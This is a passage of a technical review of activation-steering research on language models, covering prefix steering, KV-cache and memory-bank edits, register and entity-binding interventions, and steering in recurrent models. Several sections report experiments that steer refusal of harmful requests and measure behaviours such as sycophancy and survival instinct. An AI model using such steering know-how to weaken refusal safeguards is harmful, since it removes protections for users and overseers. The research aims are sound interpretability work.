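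The formula is exact if r does not change the attention scores, and the error bound grows as r changes them more. The formula also holds for only one reader at a time. A second reader that gives 3/4 of its attention to the first position would receive three times as much from the 4λ edit as from uniform steering.

This helps to explain why the last prompt token tolerated so much more steering than all tokens together in the tests by Gao and colleagues. A single token that receives a small share of the attention needs stronger steering to have the same effect.

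Zhu and Zhu checked the formula in OLMo 3 7B by comparing single-token steering with steering at 128 positions at strength 0.1. Of the strengths they tried, β* came closest on average to reproducing the attention output. But they don't recommend using β*, because an edit that imitated full steering perfectly would also reproduce its damage.

### Steering only the start

Zhu and Zhu's Prefix Steering adds a vector at the last prompt token and optionally a few tokens after it, then stops. They tested it with one and five steered tokens in Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B. Three of the five tasks were replying safely to harmful requests, expressing positive sentiment and being polite. The other two were giving the final answer to a maths problem inside a LaTeX box and giving it in plain text.

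Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and reduced accuracy less on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) or on the maths problems. In OLMo 3 7B, steering for longer added modest control but lowered accuracy more. Fading the vector out, or adapting its strength to each token, sometimes gave more control than steering a short prefix but didn't consistently improve both control and accuracy.

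Part of this advantage may come from how they chose the steering strengths. They tried four, each ten times the last, and picked the one that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered accuracy. If full steering worked best somewhere between two of those values, the comparison would understate its performance.

The two format tasks are the most informative because the model must reason normally first and apply the format only in its last line. An edit at the last prompt token still influenced that line. Methods such as PSR learn how strongly to steer each token, but here nothing outside the model determined when the edit should take effect.

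Prompting worked well for boxed answers, but steering worked better for plain ones. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models tend to box mathematical answers, so an instruction to write them plainly has to overcome that tendency. In both tasks, the vector only had to favour one of two familiar endings, without carrying information specific to the request.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained vectors to steer only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. They learned the vectors' strength and direction together. The table compares this method with trained vectors at every token. AxBench scores are again out of 2, and the maths figures are percentages of correct answers with the same steering active.

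| Test | Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | Every token | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| AxBench | Four prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| AxBench | Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Maths | No steering | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Maths | Every token | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Maths | Four prompt tokens | 50.3 | 66.8 | 79.2 |
| Maths | Prompting | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |

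Steering every token nearly destroyed the models' ability to solve the maths problems. Steering four tokens left most of it intact, and prompting did even less damage.

The maths prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, compared with around 20 in an AxBench sample. On these prompts, the four-token method scored lower than full steering for concept expression in the two Gemma models (0.39 against 0.70, and 0.58 against 0.75), but higher in Qwen (1.08 against 0.90). Four tokens probably receive a smaller share of the attention in a longer prompt, so a strength learned on short prompts may be too low. This seems to have affected the larger model less. Full steering was also more robust when the prompt included an instruction to avoid the concept.

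Bao and colleagues found that the best direction for prompt tokens differs from the best direction for the whole sequence, and they warn against simply moving an existing vector from one to the other. Zhu and Zhu succeeded with ordinary difference-in-means vectors, but they took them from the last prompt token, retuned the strength and tested only five behaviours. The 500 concepts in AxBench are more varied, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

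### Altered activations or written text?

Zhu and Zhu do not establish how the effect of a brief edit lasts. After they steered one token in OLMo 3 7B, the model began its reply to a request for drug synthesis with "Sorry" and went on to refuse. The refusal may have continued because later tokens attended to the altered activations in the cache, or the word "Sorry" alone may have been enough to sustain it.

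Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, separated these two routes in a different setting. They made a steering vector from passages that describe good and bad feelings. A model then wrote six passages about each of two places with meaningless labels, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and they steered it only during the turns about one of them. With steering off, the model chose a zone to continue in. They measured

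m = ln p(steered zone) − ln p(other zone)

once with the original cache, and once with a cache that they recomputed from the same text without steering. The second measurement gives the effect of the text alone. The difference between the two gives the additional effect of the stored activations.

In OLMo 2 32B, both effects grew with the steering strength, and positive steering made the model favour the steered zone. In a stricter version, the model wrote all the passages without steering, and Berg and Kaiser added the vector only while rebuilding the cache, so the text was identical at every strength. The stored activations still changed the choice by a similar amount. This happened in five of the seven models, all except Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B. Random vectors of the same length had effects close to zero.

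Negative steering in the rebuilt cache could reverse the model's preference even when the passages about a zone were positive. Most models could still repeat an earlier passage word for word, so the edit changed the choice without erasing the content of the text.

For the same total amount of steering, one strong exposure tended to have more effect than several weak ones. The stored activations had little effect in the base version of OLMo 2 32B, and the effect emerged mainly when its developers trained it on preferences between replies. An edit can therefore remain in the cache without affecting the model's behaviour.

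In the zone experiment, the same vector affected the model's choice differently depending on which zone's tokens it was applied to. Later tokens therefore used the edit in comparing two parts of the text. The effect depended less on whose experience the text described. Steering passages about a visitor called Maya moved the model's own choice about as much as steering passages about the model's own visits, and predictions for a third person who had never been to either zone also moved.

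These edits covered whole turns, so the experiment doesn't show what happens after steering a single token. The same method would work for Prefix Steering. A researcher could stop each solution to a maths problem just before its final line and let the model finish it under four conditions:

| | Cache computed with the one-token edit | Cache computed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Text from a steered run | Both routes | Text alone |
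| Text from an unsteered run | Activations alone | Neither |

If the requested format appeared with the steered text and an ordinary cache, the text would be enough to carry the effect, whereas if it appeared with the unsteered text and the edited cache, the activations would be enough. A further test could restore only the steered token's cache entry, leaving the reply's entries unchanged. If the format persisted, the reply's activations would already carry the effect.

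I suspect text matters more for refusal, where the first word commits the model to refusing or complying, and activations matter more for the format of an answer that comes hundreds of tokens later.

### Editing stored keys and values

Instead of editing an activation and letting the model compute keys and values from it, a researcher can edit the cache directly. The method of Belitsky and colleagues, cache steering, processes the prompt normally and then changes the entry of one token in every layer:

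K* = K + c_K S_K

V* = V + c_V S_V

Belitsky and colleagues wanted small models to reason step by step. They computed S_K and S_V as the differences in mean keys and mean values between prompts whose worked examples included the reasoning and prompts whose examples gave only the answers. They edited the cached keys and values of the prompt's last token, then added a neutral token, such as a line break, after it. The model predicts the first word of the reply from the neutral token, which can already attend to the edited entry.

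For a later token with query qᵢ, the edit changes the edited token's attention score by c_K qᵢ·S_K/√d. It also adds c_V S_V to the head's output, multiplied by the attention weight the edited token now receives, so a later token that doesn't attend to the edited token receives none of this term. The size of the effect therefore depends on the later token, but the direction of the added value in each head is the same for all later tokens.

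Belitsky and colleagues argue that editing the KV cache avoids the build-up that can make activation steering unstable as edits spread up through the layers. A stored key or value gets no further processing, so they can edit every layer without the edits compounding at that token. New tokens that attend to the edited entries still carry the changes upwards, so cache editing removes only part of the build-up.

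The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Llama 3.2 3B on four reasoning tests. The prompt was "Let's think step by step", and the activation steering method was CAA.

| Method | ARC-Challenge (science) | GSM8K (maths) | CommonsenseQA | PIQA (physical common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 68.5 | 70.3 | 69.4 |
| Activation steering | 74.2 | 68.4 | 69.1 | 72.3 |
| Cache steering | 79.3 | 67.2 | 72.3 | 73.3 |
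| Prompt | 77.1 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 76.9 |
| Prompt and cache steering | 79.5 | 72.1 | 72.5 | 76.9 |

In all six small and medium-sized models that Belitsky and colleagues tested, cache steering raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge and did better than the prompt. The gain in Llama 3.2 3B shrank from 5 points to 3 when the model sampled its words instead of always choosing the most likely one. On GSM8K, cache steering changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points in every model, raising it in some and lowering it in others.

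The edit did make the models' replies longer. Replies from Llama 3.2 3B averaged 160 tokens without steering, 181 with the prompt and 285 with cache steering. Longer reasoning evidently helped more with science questions than with these maths problems. On a subset of the MATH benchmark, cache steering raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 66.2% to 73.6%, while the prompt lowered it to 62.7%.

Belitsky and colleagues also made separate vectors for five styles of reasoning and tested them on 20 questions with a 360-million-parameter model. Between 90% and 95% of replies matched the intended style for numbered steps, causal chains and analogies. Only 15% matched it for a format in which each premise is in brackets and leads to an inference. Many of those replies opened with a word in brackets and then continued in ordinary prose. The one-time edit could start this pattern but not sustain it,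 perhaps because the pattern was rare in the model's training data.

Editing the values seems to matter more than editing the keys. In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy on ARC-Challenge changed little as c_K went from 0 to 0.4, and the best c_V was about 6. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) reports a sharper contrast: editing keys at a strength of 1 reduced coherence to 27%, while editing values alone worked, and editing only the middle third of the layers gave the full effect. The paper attributes this to rotary encoding, which rotates keys but not values, so adding keys with different rotations gives a meaningless mixture.

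### Slots that each query can use or ignore

Cache steering changes an existing entry, the one that represents the last token of the prompt. In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add new entries instead. They take a short text that never appears in the conversation, such as a description of a warm and caring assistant, run it through the model, and compute keys and values from its activations. They store these in a separate memory bank that only selected heads in a few layers can attend to.

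For each query q, the bank gets a score

E = ln[(1/M) Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d)] + g

where M is the number of slots and g is a gain that the researcher sets. The conversation gets a score of the same kind, without the gain. A softmax over the two scores gives the bank a share π of the attention, and the head's output is

(1 − π) u_conversation + π u_bank

where each u is the attention-weighted average of the values in that source. If the conversation scores 0, a query that gives the bank a score of 2 takes 88% of its output from the bank, while a query that gives it −2 takes 12%.

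The query therefore determines both how much the head takes from the bank and which slots it reads, so the size and direction of the addition can change from token to token. A steering vector with a separate strength for each token can change only the size. But like a prefix in prefix-tuning, the bank can't change the relative attention a head gives to the tokens of the conversation.

In practice, the bank's share depends less on context than the formula suggests. A high gain tends to keep that share large whatever the conversation contains. In Qwen3 30B, Liu and colleagues also set the conversation's score to zero to save computation, so the bank's share doesn't fall when the conversation contains something more relevant.

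They compared the method with prompting and CAA in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 30B. The questionnaire row shows how far the target trait moved on a five-point scale, minus the average movement of the other four Big Five traits. The free writing row shows only the target trait's movement. In the last two rows, a user asks for a different manner partway through a conversation, for instance anxious instead of dismissive. A judge model scored the replies on both manners, reported as the new manner's score minus the old one's, and on quality.

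| Test | Model | Prompting | CAA | Memory Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Llama | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Questionnaire | Qwen3 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Free writing | Llama | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Free writing | Qwen3 | 1.00 | −0.07 | 1.47 |
| Change of manner (quality) | Llama | 1.18 (7.58) | 1.55 (7.34) | 1.52 (7.00) |
| Change of manner (quality) | Qwen3 | 0.44 (8.54) | 0.53 (8.44) | 0.82 (7.75) |

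On personality, Memory Inception moved the target trait more than CAA did in both models and was about as effective as prompting. In the Llama conversations, CAA did slightly better than Memory Inception, and its replies were slightly better too. A constant vector suits a change of manner because the change applies to every later reply. A researcher can also swap a CAA vector without editing the transcript, which is the main practical advantage of a memory bank here.

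Memory Inception's lead over CAA in Qwen3 is doubtful. Liu and colleagues report overall scores of 0.82 for Memory Inception and 0.53 for CAA, but when they break the results down into 18 combinations of conversation length and type of change, CAA scores higher in 10. A simple average over the 18 gives 0.75 for Memory Inception and 0.81 for CAA. Uneven numbers of scored replies might explain some of this discrepancy, but the gap is large.

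The comparison also puts prompting at a disadvantage, because the researchers left the original instruction in the conversation without updating it. When they supplied a new instruction at the point of change, the simple average for prompting in Qwen3 rose from 0.39 to 0.84. Prompting's quality also stayed higher, with a simple average of 8.1 compared with 6.8 for Memory Inception.

A bank may still help when a long conversation weakens the prompt's effect. Liu and colleagues placed text written in the opposite style before a conversation and scored how well each target manner lasted. For an anxious manner in Qwen3, prompting's score fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 10 as this text grew from 8,000 to 24,000 tokens, while Memory Inception's stayed at about 6.2. But for a dismissive manner in Llama at the longest length, prompting scored 8.5, Memory Inception 3.9 and CAA 1.2.

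Liu and colleagues stored descriptions of a manner in their banks and, in other tests, advice on solving physics and maths problems. A bank could also hold a conditional instruction, such as to agree with the user only when the user's claim is true. Comparing that bank with the same instruction in the prompt, for users who are right and users who are wrong, would show whether the model can apply a stored condition to the conversation at later tokens or only picks up the instruction's general tone.

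## State tracking and entity binding: edits that later tokens compute from

If later tokens compute with an edited activation, the edit's effect should change whenever the computation does. This is hard to test in conversation because nobody can write down the exact rule connecting a user's claim to the reply. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) instead trains models on a task with a known rule. Its results are the strongest evidence so far that an edit at one token can control a computation that spans several.

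### A task in which order matters

The model reads a starting state and a list of moves, and has to work out the final state. In one version, the eight states are the quaternions 1, i, j, k and their negatives, which multiply as follows:

ij = k, jk = i, ki = j, ji = −k, kj = −i, ik = −j, and i² = j² = k² = −1

Each move multiplies the current state from the left by i, j, −i or −j. Starting from 1, the moves i, j, i give:

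| Move | Calculation | New state |
|---|---|---|
| i | i · 1 | i |
| j | j · i | −k |
| i | i · (−k) | j |

Swapping the first two moves would make the state after them k instead of −k. The order of the moves affects the sign but not the letter, so the model has to track the sign. Another version uses the symmetries of a square (the dihedral group), where the letter works the same way but the sign follows a different rule.

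Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out the state after every move before giving its final answer. They call this trace supervision. The model used arbitrary tokens in place of the mathematical symbols, one for the letter and another for the sign.

### Editing the state without changing the text

To test whether the model computes from the state it has written, Shih and colleagues gave it a correct trace up to some state s, such as −k. At the token recording the sign, they edited the residual stream h before layer 12 of 28:

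h + Π_U(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

Here s̃ is the same state with the opposite sign, and μ(s) is the average activation in state s. Π_U keeps only the part of the difference that lies in U, a subspace estimated from the differences between plus and minus states. The edit is called rank-16 because U has 16 dimensions.

The token is already part of the input, so it remains "minus" in the text, and the layers below the edit process it as usual. But in the layers above, later positions that attend to the token use an activation shifted towards "plus".

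The next sign matched the result of applying the move to the edited state in 80% of cases in the quaternion version and 91% in the dihedral version. Control edits of the same rank, in random directions or in directions perpendicular to U, produced a match in about 2% of cases. In Mistral 7B, trained the same way, the edit worked in 93% and 94% of cases.

The controls may be weaker than they look. The description suggests that they project the same difference onto other directions. If so, a random 16-dimensional subspace of the 3,584-dimensional residual stream would keep only about 0.4% of the difference's squared length, and the random edit would barely change the activation.

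### Changing the state or only the answer

An edit could also produce the right sign by pushing the model towards that sign directly. The two explanations make different predictions when the next move varies. Suppose the state is −k and the edit changes it to k:

| Next move | No edit | Move applied to edited state | Constant push towards minus |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | j | −j | −j |
| j | −i | i | −i |
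| −i | −j | j | −j |
| −j | i | −i | −i |

A constant push gives the same sign for every move, so it agrees with the edited state for only two of the four moves. A changed answer shows that the edit has an effect, but to show that it changed the state the model computes from, we need to see later operations use the new value according to the rule.

In their move-swap control, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state fixed and compared moves that should lead to different signs. The model chose the sign required by the actual move more often than the sign required by the alternative move, by 57 percentage points in the quaternion version and 68 in the dihedral version. If the edit pushed the model toward the same sign regardless of the move, the gap would be about zero.

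Alternatively, the edit might work by copying in a next state the model had already computed, since the prompt lists all the moves before the trace begins. To test this, the researchers inserted an activation from a different sequence, where the model was in the desired state but the next move led to the opposite sign. In the quaternion version, the model followed the current sequence's move in 80% of cases and continued as in the source sequence in 20%. In the dihedral version, the split was 90% to 10%.

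These controls leave one ambiguity because of the choice of groups. Reversing the sign of a state reverses the sign of the next state whatever the move, so the model could be applying the move to the edited state, or applying it to the original state and then reversing the sign. In the second case the edit would act as an instruction to reverse the next sign, although that is also all a minus sign does in a product. Editing the letter would be a stricter test. For example, changing k to i should reverse the next sign if the move is j but not if it is i.

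The effect also appeared when the model wrote its own trace, though less reliably in the quaternion version. Among traces that were correct up to the edit, the next sign followed the edited state in 66% of quaternion cases and 90% of dihedral cases. The final answer followed it in 72% and 85%, respectively. But once the model has written the altered next state, it can read that state from the text, so the final-answer rates don't show that later steps still use the edited activation.

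### How the edit reaches the next state

Shih and colleagues looked for the route of the edit's effect by disabling 38 candidate components one at a time, some of which were single attention connections from one token to another in a particular layer. They measured the effect as the share of cases that followed the edited state minus the share that followed the original.

In the quaternion version, one connection in layer 22, from the edited sign token to the position that predicts the next sign, accounted for 94% of this effect. No other candidate accounted for more than 15%, and disabling the matching connection from the letter token made almost no difference. Disabling the layer-22 connection left the model split about evenly between the two signs, which removed its preference for the edited state but did not restore its preference for the original state.

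In the dihedral version, the same connection accounted for only 24% of the effect, while disabling it together with three others removed 68.7% on average. So a state that occupies only one or two dimensions can reach later tokens by several routes. The experiment shows that the edited information travels through attention, but not whether the edit changes the attention weights or only the values they are applied to.

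### Function vectors in the same task

The comparison with ordinary steering uses function vectors, introduced by Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They found that when a prompt demonstrates a task through examples, a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task. To build a function vector, a researcher finds the heads whose average outputs best restore the right answer when the examples are scrambled, then sums those outputs. Adding the vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without examples.

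Shih and colleagues adapted this method to their quaternion model. They averaged head outputs over 1,024 traces and chose five heads. For each letter, they built a vector that pointed from one sign to the other. On held-out examples, these vectors produced the intended next sign 64.3% of the time, compared with 80% for the rank-16 edit described above, which they call the register edit.

Only 5.7% to 13.4% of the function vector's squared length lay in the subspace U, so Shih and colleagues conclude that the vector did not write directly to the register they had identified. They allow that later layers might convert it into a write to that register.

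A direct effect is more plausible than this suggests. The added function vector was 2.19 times as long as the register edit, and the median cosine similarity between them was 0.254. Its component along the register edit was roughly 2.19 × 0.254 ≈ 0.56 times as long as the edit, which is enough to move an average activation just past the midpoint between plus and minus. Removing this component and steering with the rest would show whether the function vector's effect depends on it. The move-swap control would show whether that effect follows the rule.

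### Does steering recreate the natural activation?

A steering vector might work by putting the model into the internal state that a suitable prompt would produce. Shih and colleagues call this the correspondence hypothesis. They tested it on two word tasks, using models that had no extra training. Qwen2.5 7B turned present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama 3.1 8B translated English words into Spanish.

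For each test, they wrote a prompt with ten correct examples and another with the same answers shuffled among the examples. They then tried to make the model answer the shuffled prompt correctly by editing the activation at its last token. For reference, they replaced this activation with the one from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. The table gives the other edits' effects as a fraction of this replacement's effect, measured by the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one.

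| Edit at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector, full strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Natural change, scaled to the function vector's length | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.18 | −0.32 |

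The natural change is the difference between the activations from the correct and the shuffled prompt. The function vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Transplanting the natural activation at one layer had almost no effect, and neither did using a function vector of natural size. So successful steering does not have to recreate the state that a prompt produces at that layer. In Llama, only the correct task's function vector worked, but in Qwen, another task's vector worked at least as well.

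The choice of layer probably contributes to this result. The function vectors come from attention heads that appear to be in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, but Shih and colleagues added them after layers 7 and 8. In a normal run, those heads have not yet produced any output at that point, so the last token may contain little information about the task. Repeating the comparison just after the heads would more fairly test whether steering reproduces their natural effect.

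Two further tests suggest that the vector doesn't set up a lasting state. When Shih and colleagues subtracted the vector a few layers after adding it, its task-specific effect vanished. Much of the effect survived only when they subtracted it late in the network. They also assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. Without steering, the models mostly followed the new assignment. The vector's effect should have reversed too if the vector represented "the correct answer", but it did not.

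### Swapping which attribute belongs to whom

The register experiment relied on special training, but models with ordinary training also store some relations between tokens in a form that researchers can edit. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave LLaMA 30B short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They then asked which city one of the two people lived in. To answer, the model has to keep track of which country goes with which person, a problem known as binding.

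They proposed that the model tags each pair with a shared binding ID. In their account, the activations at the name and country tokens of pair n are sums:

name token: f(name) + bₙ

country token: g(country) + cₙ

The vectors bₙ and cₙ depend on the pair but not on the particular name or country. When a question mentions Alice, the model looks up the country whose tag matches Alice's.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated c₂ − c₁ by averaging over 500 samples. They added the difference to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's, in every layer. They separately made the corresponding change to the names, and then changed both together. The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the original text. Guessing between the two options would score 50%.

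| Tags swapped | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Countries | 0 | 3 |
| Names | 0 | 1 |
| Names and countries | 97 | 99 |
| Countries, with random vectors of the same length | 98 | 100 |

Swapping either set of tags reversed the answers almost every time, although the text didn't change. Swapping both restored the original pairing, so the effect depends on the match between tokens, not on either token alone. Tokens in the two pairs receive opposite vectors. This kind of edit can reverse a preference where uniform steering of a single attention head can't.

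As with the register, later reasoning used the altered pairing. In a harder task, the question included extra facts (the person living in Paris likes tan, the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on) and asked which colour one of the people liked. LLaMA 65B answered 73% and 79% of these questions correctly for the first and second person. Swapping the country tags reduced agreement with the original text to 25% and 28%, close to what a complete reversal would give.

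The tags seem fairly general. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags and replaced them with tags from other tasks. Tags from a task about who likes which fruit restored accuracy to 80%, compared with 88% for tags from the original task and about 31% for random vectors. In a multiple-choice task, however, the model stored each option's letter together with its text instead of giving both a shared tag. Many steering studies use multiple-choice questions, so binding edits might work differently in them.

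### How the account of binding has changed

Later work has made these tags more specific and shown that models don't rely on them alone. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that a direction in Llama 2 7B's activations encodes the order in which things appear. In one text, seven boxes held coffee, a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and some meat. They moved the activation of the token naming the first box along this direction in six equal steps, and the model's answer changed from coffee to stone, map, map, string, watch and meat in turn. Changing the size of a single edit can therefore select among several attributes, but not precisely, since the steps repeated the map and skipped the coat.

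Order is a less reliable signal in long lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger tested nine models and found that with 20 groups of items, order determined only about 20% of answers in the middle of the list. When order failed, the answer often came from a nearby group. Models also used the identity of the item in the question and a direct pointer to the answer. A formula combining all three mechanisms matched the distribution of one model's answers with an average similarity of 0.95. Order alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than assuming that every answer was equally likely. An edit that changes only the order signal should therefore be less reliable in a long text than in the two-person examples.

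If a text gives several facts about each person, the tags must distinguish the facts as well as the people. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that the activations contain a grid, with one coordinate for the person and another for the relation, such as place of birth or current home. Moving an activation from one cell to another changed the answer to match the new cell.

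The clearest example of how attention might use such signals comes from a small trained model. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained a single attention head to find the item that matched a query on two features. Swapping those features between two items' keys moved all of the head's attention from one item to the other.

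Binding edits could help test sycophancy. Suppose a prompt says that the user thinks the capital of Australia is Sydney and a colleague thinks it is Canberra. Swapping the binding tags would attribute each claim to the other person while leaving the prompt's text the same. If the model's answer then moved towards Canberra, that would suggest the answer depends on which claim the model attributes to the user. If the answer didn't move, and a separate question confirmed that the swap had worked, the presence of the claims might matter more than who made them.

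### What these edits require

Editing a register can only work if the model has one. Shih and colleagues compared their trained model with the original model and with one fine-tuned on the same moves but with only the final answers. The edit left both comparison models at chance. In the quaternion version, a classifier predicted the next sign from their activations with at most 54% accuracy, so they had probably not learned the rule and the failure is unsurprising. In the dihedral version, a classifier reached about 75%, but the edit still failed, so information can be readable from a model's activations even if the model doesn't compute from it in an editable form.

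A model can also have an editable state without writing out a trace. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models to continue patterns such as ABA and ABB, with no intermediate steps. They edited the third token of the example by subtracting the average activation for one pattern and adding the average for the other. When any token could fill either role in training, the edit switched the answer to the other pattern in 98% of cases. The edit almost never worked when each token always had the same role, though those models still answered familiar problems almost perfectly. So a model can give the right answers without a variable that an edit can change, and varied training data makes such a variable more likely.

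Larger pretrained models may not keep a running state. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, had models track objects as a text described them being put into boxes, removed and moved. Linear classifiers applied to CodeLlama 13B just before its answer could tell whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, but accuracy stayed below 30% for the location of every mentioned object. The model seems to collect the relevant facts only when it reaches the question. If so, no single token in the middle of the text holds a complete state to edit.

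Sometimes the model instead stored a crude tag. An instruction to remove an object left this tag on the object's token, which made the model less likely to name the object for any box. When the text said to remove the hat from Box 0, but the hat was in Box 3, CodeLlama usually left it out of Box 3's contents. Erasing the tag in one layer corrected 66% of such errors. When the text said to remove an object and then put it into another box, the same edit corrected only 24% of errors, probably because the model also has to determine which operation came last.

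*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that a token can't contain a value that appears only later in the text. In "Alice lives in the capital city of France", an edit at "Alice" can change the tag that links her to a country, but it can't change the country, which comes later. The texts in these experiments were written from templates, so the researchers knew which tokens to edit. In an ordinary conversation, they would first have to find the relevant claim, who made it and any later correction.

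Token-specific steering learned from prompts avoids some of this work by reading each activation to decide how strongly to push, but it pushes along a fixed direction. The register edit also has to know the current state, because it adds the difference when the sign is minus and subtracts it when the sign is plus. A fixed vector could set the sign to plus but couldn't reverse it in both cases. If one direction u of length one carries the sign, and m is the midpoint between the averages for plus and minus, a different kind of edit could do so:

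h − 2((h − m) · u)u

This reflects the activation across the midpoint, whichever side it started on. One would not need to know the sign in advance, but would still need to know which token records it.

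## Recurrent models: steering when tokens share one running state

Nearly all the experiments so far used transformers, which keep separate keys and values for every token. Recurrent models such as Mamba and RWKV instead carry a fixed-size state from one token to the next in each layer. Apart from some mixing between neighbouring tokens, information from earlier tokens can reach later ones only through that state, so the state holds both the effect of the steering vector and the information from the user's words.

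### How a push fades or builds up

For a single entry of the state, the update at token t is

sₜ = aₜ sₜ₋₁ + bₜ xₜ

yₜ = cₜ sₜ

Here xₜ is the layer's input, aₜ (between 0 and 1) is the share of the old state that survives, bₜ sets how much of the input the layer writes, and cₜ sets how the output yₜ reads the state. Expanding the first equation shows what an earlier token j contributes to the output at token t:

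cₜ (aₜ aₜ₋₁ ⋯ aⱼ₊₁) bⱼ xⱼ

The factor in front of xⱼ works like an attention weight, since it depends on the reading token through cₜ and on the token it reads through bⱼ. But it also depends on every token in between, because each one shrinks the old content by its own a. Unlike attention weights, these factors do not have to sum to one.

Suppose a is always 0.9 and b and c are 1. A single push of 1 then fades, while a push of 1 at every token builds up towards 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

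| Tokens since the first push | Single push | Push at every token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 4.69 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 8.91 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 9.95 |

In a single attention head, uniform steering adds the same amount to the output however long the text is. In a recurrent layer, the amount grows with the text before levelling off, so a strength that suits short replies may be too much for long ones. An edit to an early token may also fade from the recurrent state before it reaches the later token it was meant to affect, whereas an edited entry in a transformer's KV cache stays unchanged until a later token attends to it.

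Real states have many entries with different decay rates. If a is 0.99 for an entry, a single push has 82% of its strength after 20 tokens, and a constant push approaches 100 times its own size. Uniform steering therefore accumulates mostly in the entries that decay slowest, and the mixture that reaches later tokens differs from the one the researcher added.

Mamba is also selective, meaning it computes a, b and c from the current input. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) defines aₜ = exp(Δₜ A) and bₜ = Δₜ Bₜ, where A is fixed and negative and the step size Δₜ depends on the token. A larger step size writes more of the current token into the state and erases more of the past. A steering vector added to the layer's input can change Δₜ, and therefore how much of the past the state keeps. If steering lowered a from 0.9 to 0.8, a claim the user made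 20 tokens earlier would keep about 1% of its strength instead of 12%. Sycophancy might then fall because the state had lost the user's opinion, along with everything else the user said.

Position-specific steering also has to happen at the right time. *TokenGate* (2026) points out that a recurrent state summarises all the tokens processed so far, so researchers cannot remove a single token afterwards. To change how the model stores the word "Sydney", a researcher has to intervene as the model processes that word, or find a direction in the state that carries the claim.

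### The first test of CAA

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, applied CAA to recurrent models. They compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size pretrained on the same dataset, after fine-tuning both on the same chat data. They also compared RWKV-v5 7B with Llama 2 7B Chat. They used the same questions as Panickssery and colleagues.

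CAA worked on the new architecture without changes, but its effects were moderate. It shifted the probability of the answer showing the target behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. It hardly affected sycophancy in either model. These figures come from the best layer at each steering strength, so steering at one fixed layer would probably do less. In the larger pair, RWKV responded less than Llama, including on sycophancy and refusal, but more consistently.

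Paulo and colleagues also made difference-in-means vectors from the recurrent state itself, and adding these changed the models' answers. Using both kinds of vector usually had slightly more effect than using one, but less than the sum of their separate effects, probably because activation steering already changes the state in later layers. In Mamba, adding the state vector slightly weakened the response on survival instinct.

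A state vector can also be added just once, at the last token before the reply. One made from the prompts "Use French" and "Write in English" got RWKV to tell a whole story about a dog in French. This was one of several selected examples, reported without a success rate. Once the story had begun in French, the text itself would also have made the model more likely to continue in French.

Steering for sycophancy had little effect on either small model. Since the matched transformer did no better, this is evidence against recurrence as the cause. Architecture could still matter, because a vector that barely affects either model can't reveal a difference between them. The vector itself may be poor, since CAA also failed to raise sycophancy in Llama 2 13B. The gap between RWKV and Llama could come from architecture or from their different training. The test measured only a shift in agreement,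 because it didn't compare users who were right with users who were wrong.

### Multiplying activations in Mamba

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, steered Mamba by multiplying activations instead of adding a vector. Their main model has only 130 million parameters. They proceeded as follows:

1. Split each layer's parameters into sparsely used components and look for a layer where the entropy of their use jumps. This pointed to layer 20 of 24.
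2. Within that layer, find the activation subspaces that vary most with the input. This selected 668 of 768.
3. Set each of these to zero in turn and measure the loss in next-token accuracy.
4. Multiply the 435 that caused a loss of at least 2% by 5, and another 155 that made little difference by 2.

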